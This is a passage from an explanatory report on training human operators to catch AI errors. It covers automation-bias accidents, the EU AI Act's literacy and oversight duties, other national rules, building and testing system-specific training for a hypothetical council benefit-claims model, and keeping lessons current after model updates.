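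An Ethiopian Airlines crew met the same problem in March 2019. They switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS activated again, and 157 people died. Investigators and outside experts have disagreed about how far the crew's handling of speed and procedure contributed. The pilots had information about the function but no easy way to overcome it. US regulators required simulator training and a redesign of MCAS, which now compares two sensors, before they allowed the aircraft to carry passengers again.

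### What better training would have left in place

The operators in these accidents needed better training, but investigators also found broad classification criteria, confusing controls and reliance on one sensor, none of which training would have changed. Better training might have prevented a particular accident, most plausibly the collision, but nobody can test this. Hindsight also makes the missing knowledge look more obvious than it was to the people who had to choose what to teach.

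Operators also risk being blamed for decisions they had no real chance to check. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a mistake made under an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias. They apply similar reasoning to Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used to suggest targets in Gaza. Analysts reportedly sometimes spent only seconds on each suggestion. If they had no time to verify it or to act on what they found, Jovchevski and colleagues would attribute the resulting deaths to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not to the analysts' bias.

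The same distinction applies in offices where errors are less deadly. Suppose the council gives its caseworker three minutes per claim, and she confirms the model's wrong mark on a self-employed tenant without opening the invoices. If she didn't know that the model does badly with irregular income, a lesson may help. If she knew but had no time, the council needs to lower her quota or send such claims to someone else. If she opened the invoices and still confirmed the mark because her manager questions every override, more training on the model would make her more aware of its errors but would not stop her from confirming them.

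Missing evidence needs yet another remedy. If Allegheny County had replaced the full records with a summary from the same faulty queries, its screeners would have seen the same false zeros that the model received, and training them to read the score would not have restored the missing history.

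## What do laws and official guidance require?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, contains two separate duties that may limit an organisation's choice between a generic course and system-specific training. Article 4 requires every organisation that provides or uses AI to support its staff's AI literacy. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, Articles 14 and 26 also require that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its capacities and limits. An employer who overlooks the difference may assume that a generic awareness course meets both duties.

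The EU changed parts of its AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the old and new wording together. In the Act, "operator" means a company or public body, not the person who works with a system's outputs.

### Article 4: support for AI literacy

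Article 4 has applied since February 2025. It originally required organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. It now requires them to take measures to support the development of that literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The duty also covers contractors and others who use AI systems on the organisation's behalf.

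The change is smaller than it may seem, because the old duty also required only best efforts. Organisations must still take into account what their staff already know, the context in which they use AI and the people it affects. If the council showed the same one-hour video to its benefits caseworkers and its web designers, it would struggle to explain how it had considered the context. But Article 4 sets no required level, so it would be just as hard to establish how much more the caseworkers should have learned.

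The Act also defines AI literacy broadly, as the skills and knowledge to deploy AI in an informed way and an awareness of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A caseworker could meet this definition without knowing that the council's model does badly with fluctuating pay.

*AI literacy*, guidance on Article 4 from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, advises organisations to give staff a general understanding of AI and also to consider the risks of the specific system in its context. It suggests starting with the basics, moving on to the technology and risks of the AI in use, and ending with training for particular roles. This advice is not binding, and organisations can choose the content of their training. The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*, written for the earlier wording of Article 4, warned that merely asking staff to read a system's instructions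 might be "ineffective and insufficient".

The penalties for ignoring Article 4 are uncertain. The Act sets maximum fines for breaching many of its duties, but not for breaching Article 4. Each member state must set penalties for infringements of the Act, so national law could still penalise a breach of Article 4. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm.

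### Articles 14 and 26: oversight of a high-risk system

Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI that are generally high-risk, such as selecting job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. It also covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. If the council were in the EU, its benefit-claims model would very probably be high-risk. According to a summary of the amendments on IPEX, a website where EU parliaments exchange documents, a provider may conclude that a system in a listed area is not high-risk because it does only a narrow or procedural task. The council could hardly argue this, because a confirmed mark stops a tenant's rent money.

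Article 14 requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

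Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need.

Article 26(2) does not expressly require training on the particular system, but the word "necessary" is hard to read any other way. A caseworker who does not know the model's limitations, what its marks mean or how to override them is not competent to oversee it, however many generic courses she has taken.

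Article 26 requires both competence and training, separately from Article 14, which concerns how the provider designs and supplies the system. Good on-screen warnings could reduce the need for training, but they would not remove this requirement. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), a summary of the Commission's answers, also treats training people who oversee high-risk systems as a duty additional to Article 4.

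A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Each member state decides to what extent public authorities can be fined, so councils might face large fines in one country and none in another.

### When do the stricter duties apply?

The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts. The EU said it postponed them because the technical standards and the national bodies that will assess and enforce compliance were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Until December 2027, Article 4 is therefore the only one of these training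 duties that covers caseworkers using a model like the council's.

For an Annex III system put into service before 2 December 2027, the stricter duties apply only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. If the system is intended for public authorities, they apply from 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if the design has not changed. A local council in the EU that launched its model in 2026 would therefore have to comply by that date at the latest, but a bank that launched its own credit-scoring model in the same year might never have to if it made no significant changes to the design.

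It is not obvious what counts as a significant change. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the test as whether someone has "substantially modified" the system. "Significant change" and "substantial modification" are different terms in the Act, but a recital (explanatory note) in the original Act treats them as equivalent in substance. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for when it first assessed the system's compliance with the Act, and that affects that compliance or changes the system's purpose.

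This definition fits older in-house systems badly, because a system that predates the duties may never have had a conformity assessment. Routine retraining on newer claims would perhaps not count as a significant change. If the council had used the model's marks only to order a queue and then began using them to stop payments, that probably would count, because it changes what the system is for. Retraining the model could still make a caseworker's knowledge out of date, so the legal test is a poor guide to when she needs new training.

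### Why an in-house builder has both sets of duties

The council is both the provider and the deployer under the Act because it builds and uses its own model. An organisation becomes a provider if it develops a system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, the definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use".

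The council therefore becomes a provider when it starts using its own model under its own name, even though it sells nothing. It would still be the provider if it paid a contractor to build the model and then put the model into service under the council's name.

An organisation can also become a provider by adapting a system it bought. If the council adapted a general-purpose chatbot to assess benefit claims, it would change the system's intended purpose to a high-risk one and take on the provider's duties. The original supplier would then have to tell the council about "known limitations and failure modes", which would be a useful start for a training course. But the supplier does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. In that case, the council would have to find the failures through its own tests, as it would with a model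 built from scratch.

As the provider, the council must write the instructions for use. Article 13 requires these instructions to accompany every high-risk system, with no exception for systems used only in-house. The table shows how the council's data team might fill in some of the required entries, using the figures from the invented example.

| What Article 13 requires | What the data team might write |
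|---|---|
| The intended purpose | The model picks out claims for extra checks. It does not establish fraud. |
| The accuracy, and circumstances that may affect it | The model is right on 92% of all claims, but on only 60% of those from self-employed people with irregular income. |
| Performance for specific groups, when appropriate | It wrongly marks many honest agency workers, whose pay varies from week to week. |
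| Information for interpreting the output, where applicable | A mark means that the claim resembles past claims with wrong details. |
| The human oversight measures | Compare the form with payslips or invoices. Override the mark if they explain the income. |

Instructions completed this way already contain much of a system-specific course. They must also be clear and comprehensible to the people who use the system, so a validation report written for data scientists would not be enough. Under Article 9, the provider must also give deployers training where appropriate, and consider what knowledge and experience to expect of them. A vendor has to guess this about its customers, but the council's data team can ask the benefits office directly.

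Article 13 covers circumstances that are "known and foreseeable", so a provider cannot safely describe only the weaknesses it already knows about. The data team might point out that nobody has ever broken down the errors by type of income, but it seems foreseeable that a model which relies on income entries will have trouble with incomes that fluctuate. It is harder to establish how far a provider must search for less obvious weaknesses.

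The council remains both provider and deployer after launch. As deployer, it must monitor the model on the basis of its instructions and report relevant experience to the provider, which in practice means the benefits office reports to the data team. If the council has reason to think that using the model as instructed may create a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the supervisory authority.

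None of these articles expressly requires new training each time the model changes. But Article 13 requires correct instructions, and the accuracy figures in them may be wrong after the data team retrains the model. Caseworkers who learned those figures would then be relying on wrong information. With no outside customer to complain, outdated instructions may go unnoticed, especially if the same managers are responsible for both the people who write them and the people who should receive them.

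### Do other rules require training on the particular system?

Rules elsewhere differ in force and detail, but most expect training to concern the system that a person operates.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets policy for how federal agencies use AI. Its March 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, called for periodic, product- or service-specific training for operators of AI that could affect people's rights or safety. In April 2025, OMB replaced it with M-25-21, whose minimum practices for "high-impact" AI still include adequate training and assessment of operators.

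Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments that use automated systems to make administrative decisions or to support the officials who make them. It sorts these systems into four levels of increasing likely impact. For training, the second level requires only documentation on the system's design and functions, and the third also requires courses. At the fourth, staff must take courses repeatedly, and the department must have a way to verify that they have completed them.

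The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It recommends that organisations define, assess and document how operators become proficient with an AI system's performance and trustworthiness.

The EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight gives the most detailed guidance on training content, though it is not intended as a legal interpretation. It recommends that training cover at least the system's capabilities and limitations, a sample of its failures and how to respond to the most common ones. Operators should also learn which actions they are expected to take, what tools they have for correcting the system and what their checks are meant to achieve. They may need to watch mainly for false alarms or mainly for missed problems, depending on the job. Where a task has no clear right answer, they need criteria for a good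 decision.

| Text | Force | Must training concern the particular system? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Binding for all providers and deployers | Partly. The context must shape the measures, but no content is fixed. |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding for high-risk systems once the duties apply | Yes, by implication. |
| M-24-10 | Replaced in 2025 | Yes, expressly. |
| M-25-21 | Binding on US federal agencies for high-impact AI | Yes, in effect, since it ties training to operating the AI in question. |
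| Canada's directive | Binding on federal departments | Yes, on its design and functions, in more depth as impact rises. |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Yes, on its performance and trustworthiness. |
| EDPS paper | Advice | Yes, including examples of its failures. |

Agreeing on the subject of training does not settle what to teach. A course on the design of the council's model could explain which entries it uses, how the data team trained it and what the threshold for a mark is. A caseworker might pass that course and still not know which claims the model tends to get wrong. The EDPS's advice to include actual failures in training addresses this gap most directly.

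Regulators can reach the same conclusion because it sounds sensible or because they have read one another's documents, so their agreement is not independent evidence that system-specific training works. EDPS does cite research showing that exposure to failures during training can reduce automation bias. The results of the spacecraft experiments fit this finding, but those experiments did not test written descriptions of a system's weaknesses.

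### What can an organisation prove?

Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* reports that, under Article 4, organisations need no certificates and internal records of training are sufficient. Bundesnetzagentur recommends recording the type, content and duration of training, and who took part. It also advises organisations to evaluate regularly whether the measures have met their objectives.

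A completion record proves that someone attended a course, or at least clicked through it. It would be relevant evidence if the council had to show that it took measures to support AI literacy, but weak evidence that a caseworker can recognise a wrong mark on an agency worker's claim. At its strictest level, Canada's directive requires departments to verify completion, but this check does not establish what anyone can do afterwards.

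For high-risk systems, Article 26(2) of the AI Act lists competence separately from training. The Act does not prescribe a test of competence, so an organisation may offer the training record as proof of both. M-25-21 and the NIST framework come closer to addressing competence because they refer to assessing operators as well as training them, but their usefulness depends on what the assessment measures. A quiz on the definition of automation bias would count as an assessment, but an organisation would learn more by testing operators on cases where it already knows the model is wrong.

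Managers may also want to use how often operators agree with a system as evidence. EDPS describes an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. EDPS notes that this could reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether the officers were exercising their own judgement.

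The agreement rate alone does not show whether a caseworker catches the model's errors. The council's model is right on 920 of 1,000 claims, so a perfect caseworker would agree with it 92% of the time. A caseworker who overrode 80 outputs at random would have the same agreement rate but would catch only about six of the 80 errors. An inspector who saw only the training records and the agreement rate could not tell the two caseworkers apart.

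### Should the law specify the training?

The EU softened Article 4 because it considered strict literacy duties burdensome for smaller organisations and not suited to every kind of organisation. According to the summary on IPEX, the Commission originally proposed that it and the member states promote AI literacy instead of placing a duty on organisations. Deployers of high-risk systems would still have had training duties. The final text keeps a duty on organisations but gives them wide discretion.

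The case for discretion is strong where uses vary and little is at stake. A florist who drafts advertisements with a chatbot does not need the same training as a hospital that reads scans with its own model. If the law set the same hours or syllabus for both, the florist would waste time and the hospital might do only the minimum. A standard requirement would probably also favour standard courses, since a training company can sell the same one to every customer. The Bundesnetzagentur also defends flexibility, arguing that no single solution could suit every need.

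A vague duty lets an employer under pressure choose the cheapest training, which will often be a free generic course. The employer also decides how much is enough and holds most of the evidence. The European Union argues that organisations should make AI literacy a strategic priority whatever the legal duties and sanctions. Many employers may agree, but the people most exposed to a model's errors are often not customers who can go elsewhere. For example, a tenant cannot move her benefit claim to a council with better-trained caseworkers.

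A law could specify what operators must know without dictating how they learn it. It could require an organisation to record its system's known failure patterns, the evidence that reveals each one and what the operator can do about it, and then to check that operators can use this information. The florist would have little to write down, while the hospital would have more to do, mostly because more can go wrong there. A small organisation may still lack the test data and skilled staff needed to find failure patterns. Organisations could also easily comply on paper by writing a long list of limitations, which the driving experiments give most reason to avoid.

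The AI Act partly does this by combining a loose duty for all AI with stricter ones for high-risk systems. That is a reasonable compromise, but much depends on the list of high-risk uses. Suppose a manufacturer builds a model to choose which finished brake parts need a second inspection. The model is not part of the brakes, and Annex III does not mention factory inspection, so the stricter duties probably do not apply. Article 4 would then be the only one of these training duties to cover the factory's inspectors, although a fault they missed could do far more harm than a delayed benefit payment.

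## How is system-specific training built, tested and kept current?

An organisation that builds its own AI system also has to write the course on it, and can begin by asking operators what they want to know. For *Hello AI* (2019), Cai, Winter and colleagues at Google interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI model's predictions about prostate cancer. As well as the reasons for particular predictions, the pathologists wanted to know the model's strengths and limitations, its "point of view" and what its developers had designed it to do best before they started using it. They compared this to knowing a colleague's standards before asking for a second opinion.

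Google later wrote training for its own prostate-cancer assistant, which Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) describe in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*. The pathologists' questions translate easily to the benefits office:

| What the pathologists wanted to know | The caseworker's version |
|---|---|
| How well the model does overall, and on cases that people find hard | Which claims does it often get wrong, and do I do better on them? |
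| What information it uses | Which documents can I open that it does not take as input? |
| Who supplied the answers it learned from, and which way it leans | Who decided that a past claim was wrong? Does the model mark too many claims or too few? |
| What its developers optimised it for | Did the data team set the threshold to catch false details or to avoid stopping honest tenants' rent? |

The interviews show what people asked for, but not what improves their decisions. Still, the questions are specific, and the council's data team could answer most of them.

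### From accuracy figures to advice

Google's team found that accuracy figures alone did not help the pathologists, who did not know how often they were wrong on each type of case and so could not tell when to prefer the model's judgement. The engineers had already begun to compare the model with general pathologists, and found that it was particularly good at distinguishing grade group 1, the mildest cancers, from grade group 2. Pathologists sometimes graded the mildest cancers too severely.

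The team turned this into advice that started from the pathologist's own first impression. Pathologists who were unsure between the two groups should consider the assistant's suggestion carefully if it was group 1. Participants later called this the most useful part of the training. The advice covered when to give the AI more weight, which a course only about the model's failures would have left out.

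The wording of questions to the engineers also mattered. When the team asked one engineer what inputs a model took, the engineer replied "images and metadata". The team then asked what a doctor would normally consider that the model did not take in, and got much more useful answers. At the council, the equivalent question is which documents a caseworker would read that the model never receives.

Twenty pathologists used the training in a study where they graded biopsies with and without the assistant. They also received a short summary of the material in each of the eight weeks. Of the 17 who completed the final survey, nine mentioned the advice about grade groups.

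| Pathologists | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the advice | 71% | 78% |
| Did not mention it | 69% | 72% |

Pathologists who mentioned the advice gained seven points from the AI, compared with three for the others. Cai and colleagues made this comparison after the study and do not claim that the advice caused the difference. Attentive pathologists may both remember more and use an assistant better. Everyone received the training, so the study cannot show how they would have done without it. It does show that people can forget even the most useful point despite a weekly reminder.

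### The steps and their support

A course on the benefit-claims model could follow the steps below. Of these, only practice with feedback has much direct experimental support.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Collect failures from test claims, incident reports and override logs | Case studies in which developers found failures through tests and user reports |
| Rank the failures by coverage, error ratio and cost | Reasoning. The best thresholds are still an open research question. |
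| Give each failure a cue, a check and an action | Indirect evidence from pathologists, drivers and air traffic controllers |
| Add look-alike cases on which the model is right | Reasoning from a small study in which learners applied patterns too widely |
| Practise with feedback | Experiments on simulated automation, and one on an image-recognition model |
| Test on unseen cases, including seeded errors | Ordinary principles of testing, and precedent in airport security |
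| Repeat the process when the system changes | Research on how updates affect users. The triggers themselves are a matter of judgement. |

### Collecting the failures

The validation files are the best starting point because they contain both right and wrong outputs, so an analyst can calculate how often the model fails on each kind of claim. Incident reports and override logs can reveal some of the failures on kinds of claim that the files do not contain.

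An incident report about an AI system needs more confirmation than one about an ordinary software bug. Cabrera and colleagues point out that engineers can often use a single report to trace a bug to faulty code, whereas a single AI error may be a one-off. Useful reports also depend on users who understand the input and see the output directly, which caseworkers do but the tenants affected by their decisions usually do not.

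Override logs have the opposite weakness to validation files, because they contain only the cases on which a caseworker disagreed with the model. The caseworker may have been wrong, so the analyst has to use the documents to determine the right decision in each case before counting it as a model failure. The logs also omit model errors that caseworkers accepted. Fully checking a random sample of claims that nobody overrode would help to show what those errors are.

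Developers also know things they have never written down. At Google, engineers had each noticed different oddities in the prostate model, such as a tendency to label half of a gland cancerous and the other half healthy. Nobody had a complete list until the team compiled one for the course.

The records may also lack the labels needed to sort the errors. Google's data recorded the grade of each cancer but not the subtypes and tissue damage that pathologists asked about. The team at first judged these labels too expensive to add, but added them once the model had almost stopped improving, then used them to improve the model and describe its weaknesses. An organisation that includes such labels when it first collects its data avoids paying for the work twice.

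System-specific training would be easier to build, test and keep current if developers and operators worked together. Becker's Hospital Review reports that data scientists at Nebraska Medicine, a health system in Omaha, visit clinical floors and build tools alongside clinicians. It also reports that John Muir Health in California trains staff separately on each AI tool it introduces. Becker's gives no figures on whether either practice helps staff catch errors.

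### Choosing what to teach

Suppose the council's analyst has found four groups of claims that might be worth a lesson. The last column shows coverage multiplied by error ratio. Stringham and colleagues call this the error score and use it in one of their automatic methods to decide which clusters of errors to merge.

| Group | Wrong outputs | Right outputs | Coverage | Error ratio | Error score |
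|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, irregular income | 40 | 60 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Agency workers | 12 | 18 | 15% | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Tenants with a lodger | 8 | 32 | 10% | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Students sharing a flat | 12 | 188 | 15% | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The model makes as many errors on students' claims as on agency workers' claims, but only because there are so many students. Its error rate on students' claims is below average, so a warning about them would waste the caseworker's time.

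The lodger group is a harder choice because the error score gives every mistake the same weight, however harmful. Suppose all eight errors are unmarked claims where the tenant left out the lodger's rent. The caseworker would normally pass these claims without a second look, and the tenants would later have to repay money they had already spent. The council might reasonably teach this pattern despite its low score. Stringham and colleagues recommend that organisations set thresholds with the people who have a stake in the result, which here would include the benefits office and perhaps a tenants' group.

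The analyst should also confirm each pattern on new claims. If she examines 50 groups, a few will probably look bad by chance, especially small ones. A group with eight errors in 40 claims could easily have four in the next 40.

### Writing and practising the lesson

Each failure chosen for the training needs a cue the caseworker can see, independent evidence she can check and an action she has the authority to take. The air traffic controllers who were taught only about the conditions in which their tool was weak became more inclined to report conflicts but no more accurate overall. Teaching the council's caseworkers a cue without giving them evidence to check could have the same effect.

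| Cue | Check | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A marked claim from a self-employed tenant whose income varies | Compare the form with invoices and bank statements | Override the mark if they account for the income. Otherwise confirm it. |
| A marked claim from an agency worker | Compare the form with the payslips for the same weeks | Override the mark if they agree. Otherwise confirm it. |
| An unmarked claim listing an adult who is not a relative | Look for rent from a lodger in the bank statements and call notes | Send the claim for checks if the form leaves that rent out. Otherwise pass it. |

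The "otherwise" matters because the model is right on most claims in all three groups. Practice should therefore include claims from self-employed tenants whose invoices do not explain their income, where the right decision is to confirm the mark. It should also include claims just outside a pattern, such as one from a self-employed tenant who receives the same fee every month. Without these claims, a caseworker could pass the practice by overriding every mark on a self-employed person's claim.

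In each practice case, she should write down what the documents show before deciding, because people sometimes open the right evidence without taking it in. The trainer then reveals the answer. The cases need to include both wrong marks and claims wrongly left unmarked, since students in the spacecraft experiments became more careful only about the kind of failure they had experienced. The practice cases will also contain far more errors than her normal work, so she needs to know the model's true error rate.

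### Why not repair the model?

If the council can describe a failure precisely enough to teach it, it should often fix the model or have the software send those claims for a full check, rather than rely on training. A rule in the software applies to every claim, even when a caseworker has forgotten the lesson or is off sick.

Repairing the system is the right choice when the team has the necessary data, the errors are serious enough to justify the work, and tests show that the repair has not caused new failures elsewhere. Writing a course can prompt a repair. The pathologists told Google's team that missed tumours worried them more than false alarms, because nothing would draw their attention to a tumour the model missed. The team then tuned the model to miss fewer tumours.

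If a repair would take too long, the council could switch the model off for the affected group. Caseworkers would then decide those claims without a mark. This makes sense if the marks do more harm than good and staff have time for the extra work.

Automatic routing suits failures that software can recognise from the form, such as those involving self-employed people with irregular income. More elaborate methods, which Mozannar and colleagues call learning to defer, use a second model to assign each case to the person or the AI. In principle, such a system can be as accurate as the better of the two. But a second model that receives only the form cannot detect a problem that appears only on a payslip.

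Routing also uses up staff time. The self-employed and agency groups account for 130 of every 1,000 claims, but the caseworker can fully check only about 100. Somebody still has to choose which 30 or so to leave out, or the council has to pay for more checks.

Caseworkers still need training once these measures are in place, but its content changes. If the software sends the caseworker every claim from a self-employed tenant, she no longer has to recognise the group, but she still has to know which documents settle the claim and how to override the mark. Training is most valuable for known failures that the council can't repair or route to a caseworker, and for the period before a repair is ready.

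### Testing with seeded errors

The council can test whether a caseworker catches errors among ordinary claims on a busy day by using seeded errors, which are cases where the system's output is known to be wrong.

Threat image projection in airport security is a precedent. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener does not know which bags will contain one. If she reports the threat, the software identifies it as artificial, and she examines the bag again without it. If she passes the bag, she gets a message describing what she missed. Real bombs are so rare that the airport would otherwise have almost no record of whether she could detect one. The council has a similar problem with wrong unmarked claims, which are more common than bombs but are seldom discovered.

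The analogy is limited because screeners look for dangerous objects rather than a machine's mistakes, and a single picture contains most of what they need. A seeded benefit claim needs a complete and consistent file of payslips, letters and call notes. The safest source is closed claims with established answers, after the council has removed or changed the personal details. The council should not alter the output on a live claim, because a real tenant could lose rent money if the software failed to reverse the change. The software must also stop seeded claims before they reach the payment system or the investigators.

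The test cases must be new to the caseworker. Repeating claims from the practice session would test her memory, and in an office of a few dozen people, word of a memorable test case would soon spread. A useful test includes errors that fit the taught patterns, errors that don't, correct outputs that resemble the taught errors, and ordinary correct outputs. If she catches more errors that fit the patterns than she did before the course, but fewer that don't, the course may have narrowed her attention.

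The council could run the test as a separate session or hide the cases in her normal queue. A session is quicker, but she knows it is a test and will probably check more carefully than usual. Hidden cases better reflect her daily work but take longer to accumulate. If one claim in 50 contained a seeded error, she would have to process 1,000 claims to encounter 20. Staff should know that seeding takes place, but not which claims are involved. If managers use the results mainly for discipline, caseworkers may try to spot test cases instead of errors.

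### Reading the results

Suppose a caseworker's test contains 20 seeded errors and 80 correct outputs. She catches 14 errors (70%) and wrongly overrides eight correct outputs (10%). The council should report these two rates separately, because a combined score depends heavily on how many errors the test contains.

| | Result in the test | 95% interval | Same rates applied to 1,000 live claims |
|---|---|---|---|
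| Errors caught | 14 of 20 (70%) | 48% to 85% | 56 of 80 |
| Right outputs overridden | 8 of 80 (10%) | 5% to 19% | 92 of 920 |

She decided 86 of the 100 test claims correctly, compared with the 80 she would have got right by accepting every output. But errors are rarer in live work, where the same two rates would give 884 correct decisions out of 1,000, compared with 920 for the model alone. Her value there would again depend on how harmful the errors she catches are.

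The 95% interval is the range of long-run rates that are reasonably compatible with her result. A standard way to calculate it, the Wilson method, uses the observed proportion p and the number of cases n, with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval:

interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.7 and n = 20, the interval is centred on about 0.67 and extends about 0.19 on either side, from 48% to 85%. In the long run, the caseworker may therefore miss anywhere from about one in seven such errors to about half of them.

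Twenty cases are too few to rank colleagues. Someone who caught 10 of the 20 would have an interval of about 30% to 70%, which overlaps widely with hers. A pass mark would also be unreliable. If the council required 16 out of 20, a caseworker who catches 80% of errors in the long run would fail more than a third of the time. With 80 seeded errors and the same 70% result, the interval would narrow to about 59% to 79%.

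The results are more useful for judging the course than for judging individuals. If 30 caseworkers were each tested on 20 seeded errors and together caught 420 of the 600, the formula would give an interval of about 66% to 74% for the share caught. The real uncertainty would be somewhat larger, because caseworkers vary in skill and test cases vary in difficulty.

The council could choose half of its caseworkers at random to take the system-specific course first, while the others take a generic awareness course. It could then test both groups on the same unseen cases before giving the second group the specific course. This would take little extra effort and would directly compare the two kinds of training. A before-and-after comparison could mislead, since people may improve simply through experience.

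### When an update makes the lesson wrong

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that an update that improves a model can make its operators' decisions worse if it conflicts with what they have learned about the system. A related paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor who has learned over a year that she can trust an AI's advice on elderly patients. If an update makes the system more accurate overall but less accurate on elderly patients, she will trust its advice on them too much.

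The same could happen at the council. Suppose the data team retrains the model and its accuracy rises from 92% to 94%. On the 1,000 test claims, the new version corrects 50 of the 80 old errors, including 30 of the 40 on claims from self-employed people with irregular income. But it makes 30 new errors on claims the old version got right, and 25 of these are on claims from a group of 50 tenants who recently moved.

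As before, the caseworker has time for 100 full checks. For simplicity, assume that she accepts every output she does not check.

| Model and lesson | Correct outputs from the model | Errors found by full checks | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, checks on the self-employed group | 920 | 40 | 960 |
| New model, same checks as before | 940 | 10 | 950 |
| New model, half the checks on recent movers | 940 | about 30 | about 970 |

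The update improves the model but leads to fewer correct decisions until the caseworker learns the new pattern. Telling her that the model is now more accurate would not help her, and might make her think she needs to check less.

Researchers call a formerly right answer that becomes wrong a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) gives the usual measure:

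negative flip rate = cases right before and wrong now / cases right before

For the council's update, the rate is 30/920, or about 3.3%, but those 30 flips account for half of the new model's 60 errors. The paper also found no signal that worked universally for predicting which of a large language model's answers would flip. The reliable way to find flips is to run both versions on the same cases with known answers.

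*MUSCLE* (2024) points out that the negative flip rate does not count cases where the old model gave one wrong answer and the new model gives a different one. Such a change could still matter to an operator who has learned to recognise the old mistake.

Developers can reduce negative flips by penalising new errors more heavily when they retrain a model. Bansal and colleagues, who proposed this, found that ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes tasks. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) notes that the penalty generally reduces accuracy somewhat. That loss may be worthwhile for a product with millions of users, because nobody can retrain all those people. A council with a few dozen caseworkers could reasonably choose the more accurate model if it teaches them the new failures before the model goes live.

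An organization should not expect operators to notice unaided that a model has changed. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) investigated this in *What Lies Beneath?*, using face-recognition models that help people identify subjects in historical photographs. In an online experiment, each participant searched for matches to eight photographs. For each one, the software used either a 2017 or a 2021 Microsoft model, and the participant was not told which. In a separate two-week diary study, ten regular users of a website about American Civil War photographs could switch between an old and a new model themselves.

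People looking for a face among search results had difficulty noticing model updates, even though the updates affected their behaviour and performance. They also developed conflicting theories about how the models differed. Checking a benefit claim is a different task, but caseworkers might well find a change harder to spot, because they see only whether a claim is marked. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

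### Other ways a lesson goes out of date

A lesson can become wrong even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a large local employer starts hiring freelancers, and claims from self-employed people with irregular income rise from 100 to 200 in every 1,000. If the model's error rates within and outside this group stay the same, total errors rise from 80 to about 116. The caseworker still understands the pattern correctly, but her 100 full checks now cover only half of the group.

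A further risk with a system built on a supplier's language model is that the supplier may replace the model. The organisation should use a fixed version where the supplier offers one, and find out when it will be withdrawn. It should treat a replacement as a new system until tests show otherwise. The tests should repeat each case to separate real changes from the ordinary variation in a language model's answers.

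The data team should watch for such changes and have agreed triggers for telling the benefits office that caseworkers need new training. The triggers below are reasonable practice, but experiments have not established them as rules.

| Event | What the data team does | When caseworkers need a new lesson |
|---|---|---|
| The team retrains the model or moves the threshold for a mark | It runs both versions on the same claims before release. | A taught pattern has disappeared, or a new one is serious enough to teach. |
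| A supplier replaces an underlying language model | It repeats the whole failure analysis. | Before release, unless the important failures are unchanged. |
| The form, the benefit rules or the mix of claimants changes | It checks a fresh random sample of claims in full. | The change affects which claims most deserve a full check. |
| The council uses the marks for a new purpose | It works out with the benefits office what each kind of error would now cost. | Always, because the right action may have changed. |
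| Caseworkers catch fewer seeded errors or override more right outputs | It checks whether the change is larger than chance would explain. | The results point to a gap in knowledge and not to workload or missing documents. |
| Six months pass without any of these events | It repeats a short test on unseen cases. | The results have slipped. |

The six-month interval is arbitrary, and a council that retrains its model every few weeks would need to test more often. The council should also tell caseworkers explicitly when a new lesson replaces an old one. A caseworker who keeps looking for errors in self-employed tenants' claims after the model has been fixed is wasting checks she could use on other claims. Since half of Google's pathologists did not mention their most useful advice even with weekly reminders, it would be sensible to display the current advice beside each claim it applies to.

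### Operators who review actions

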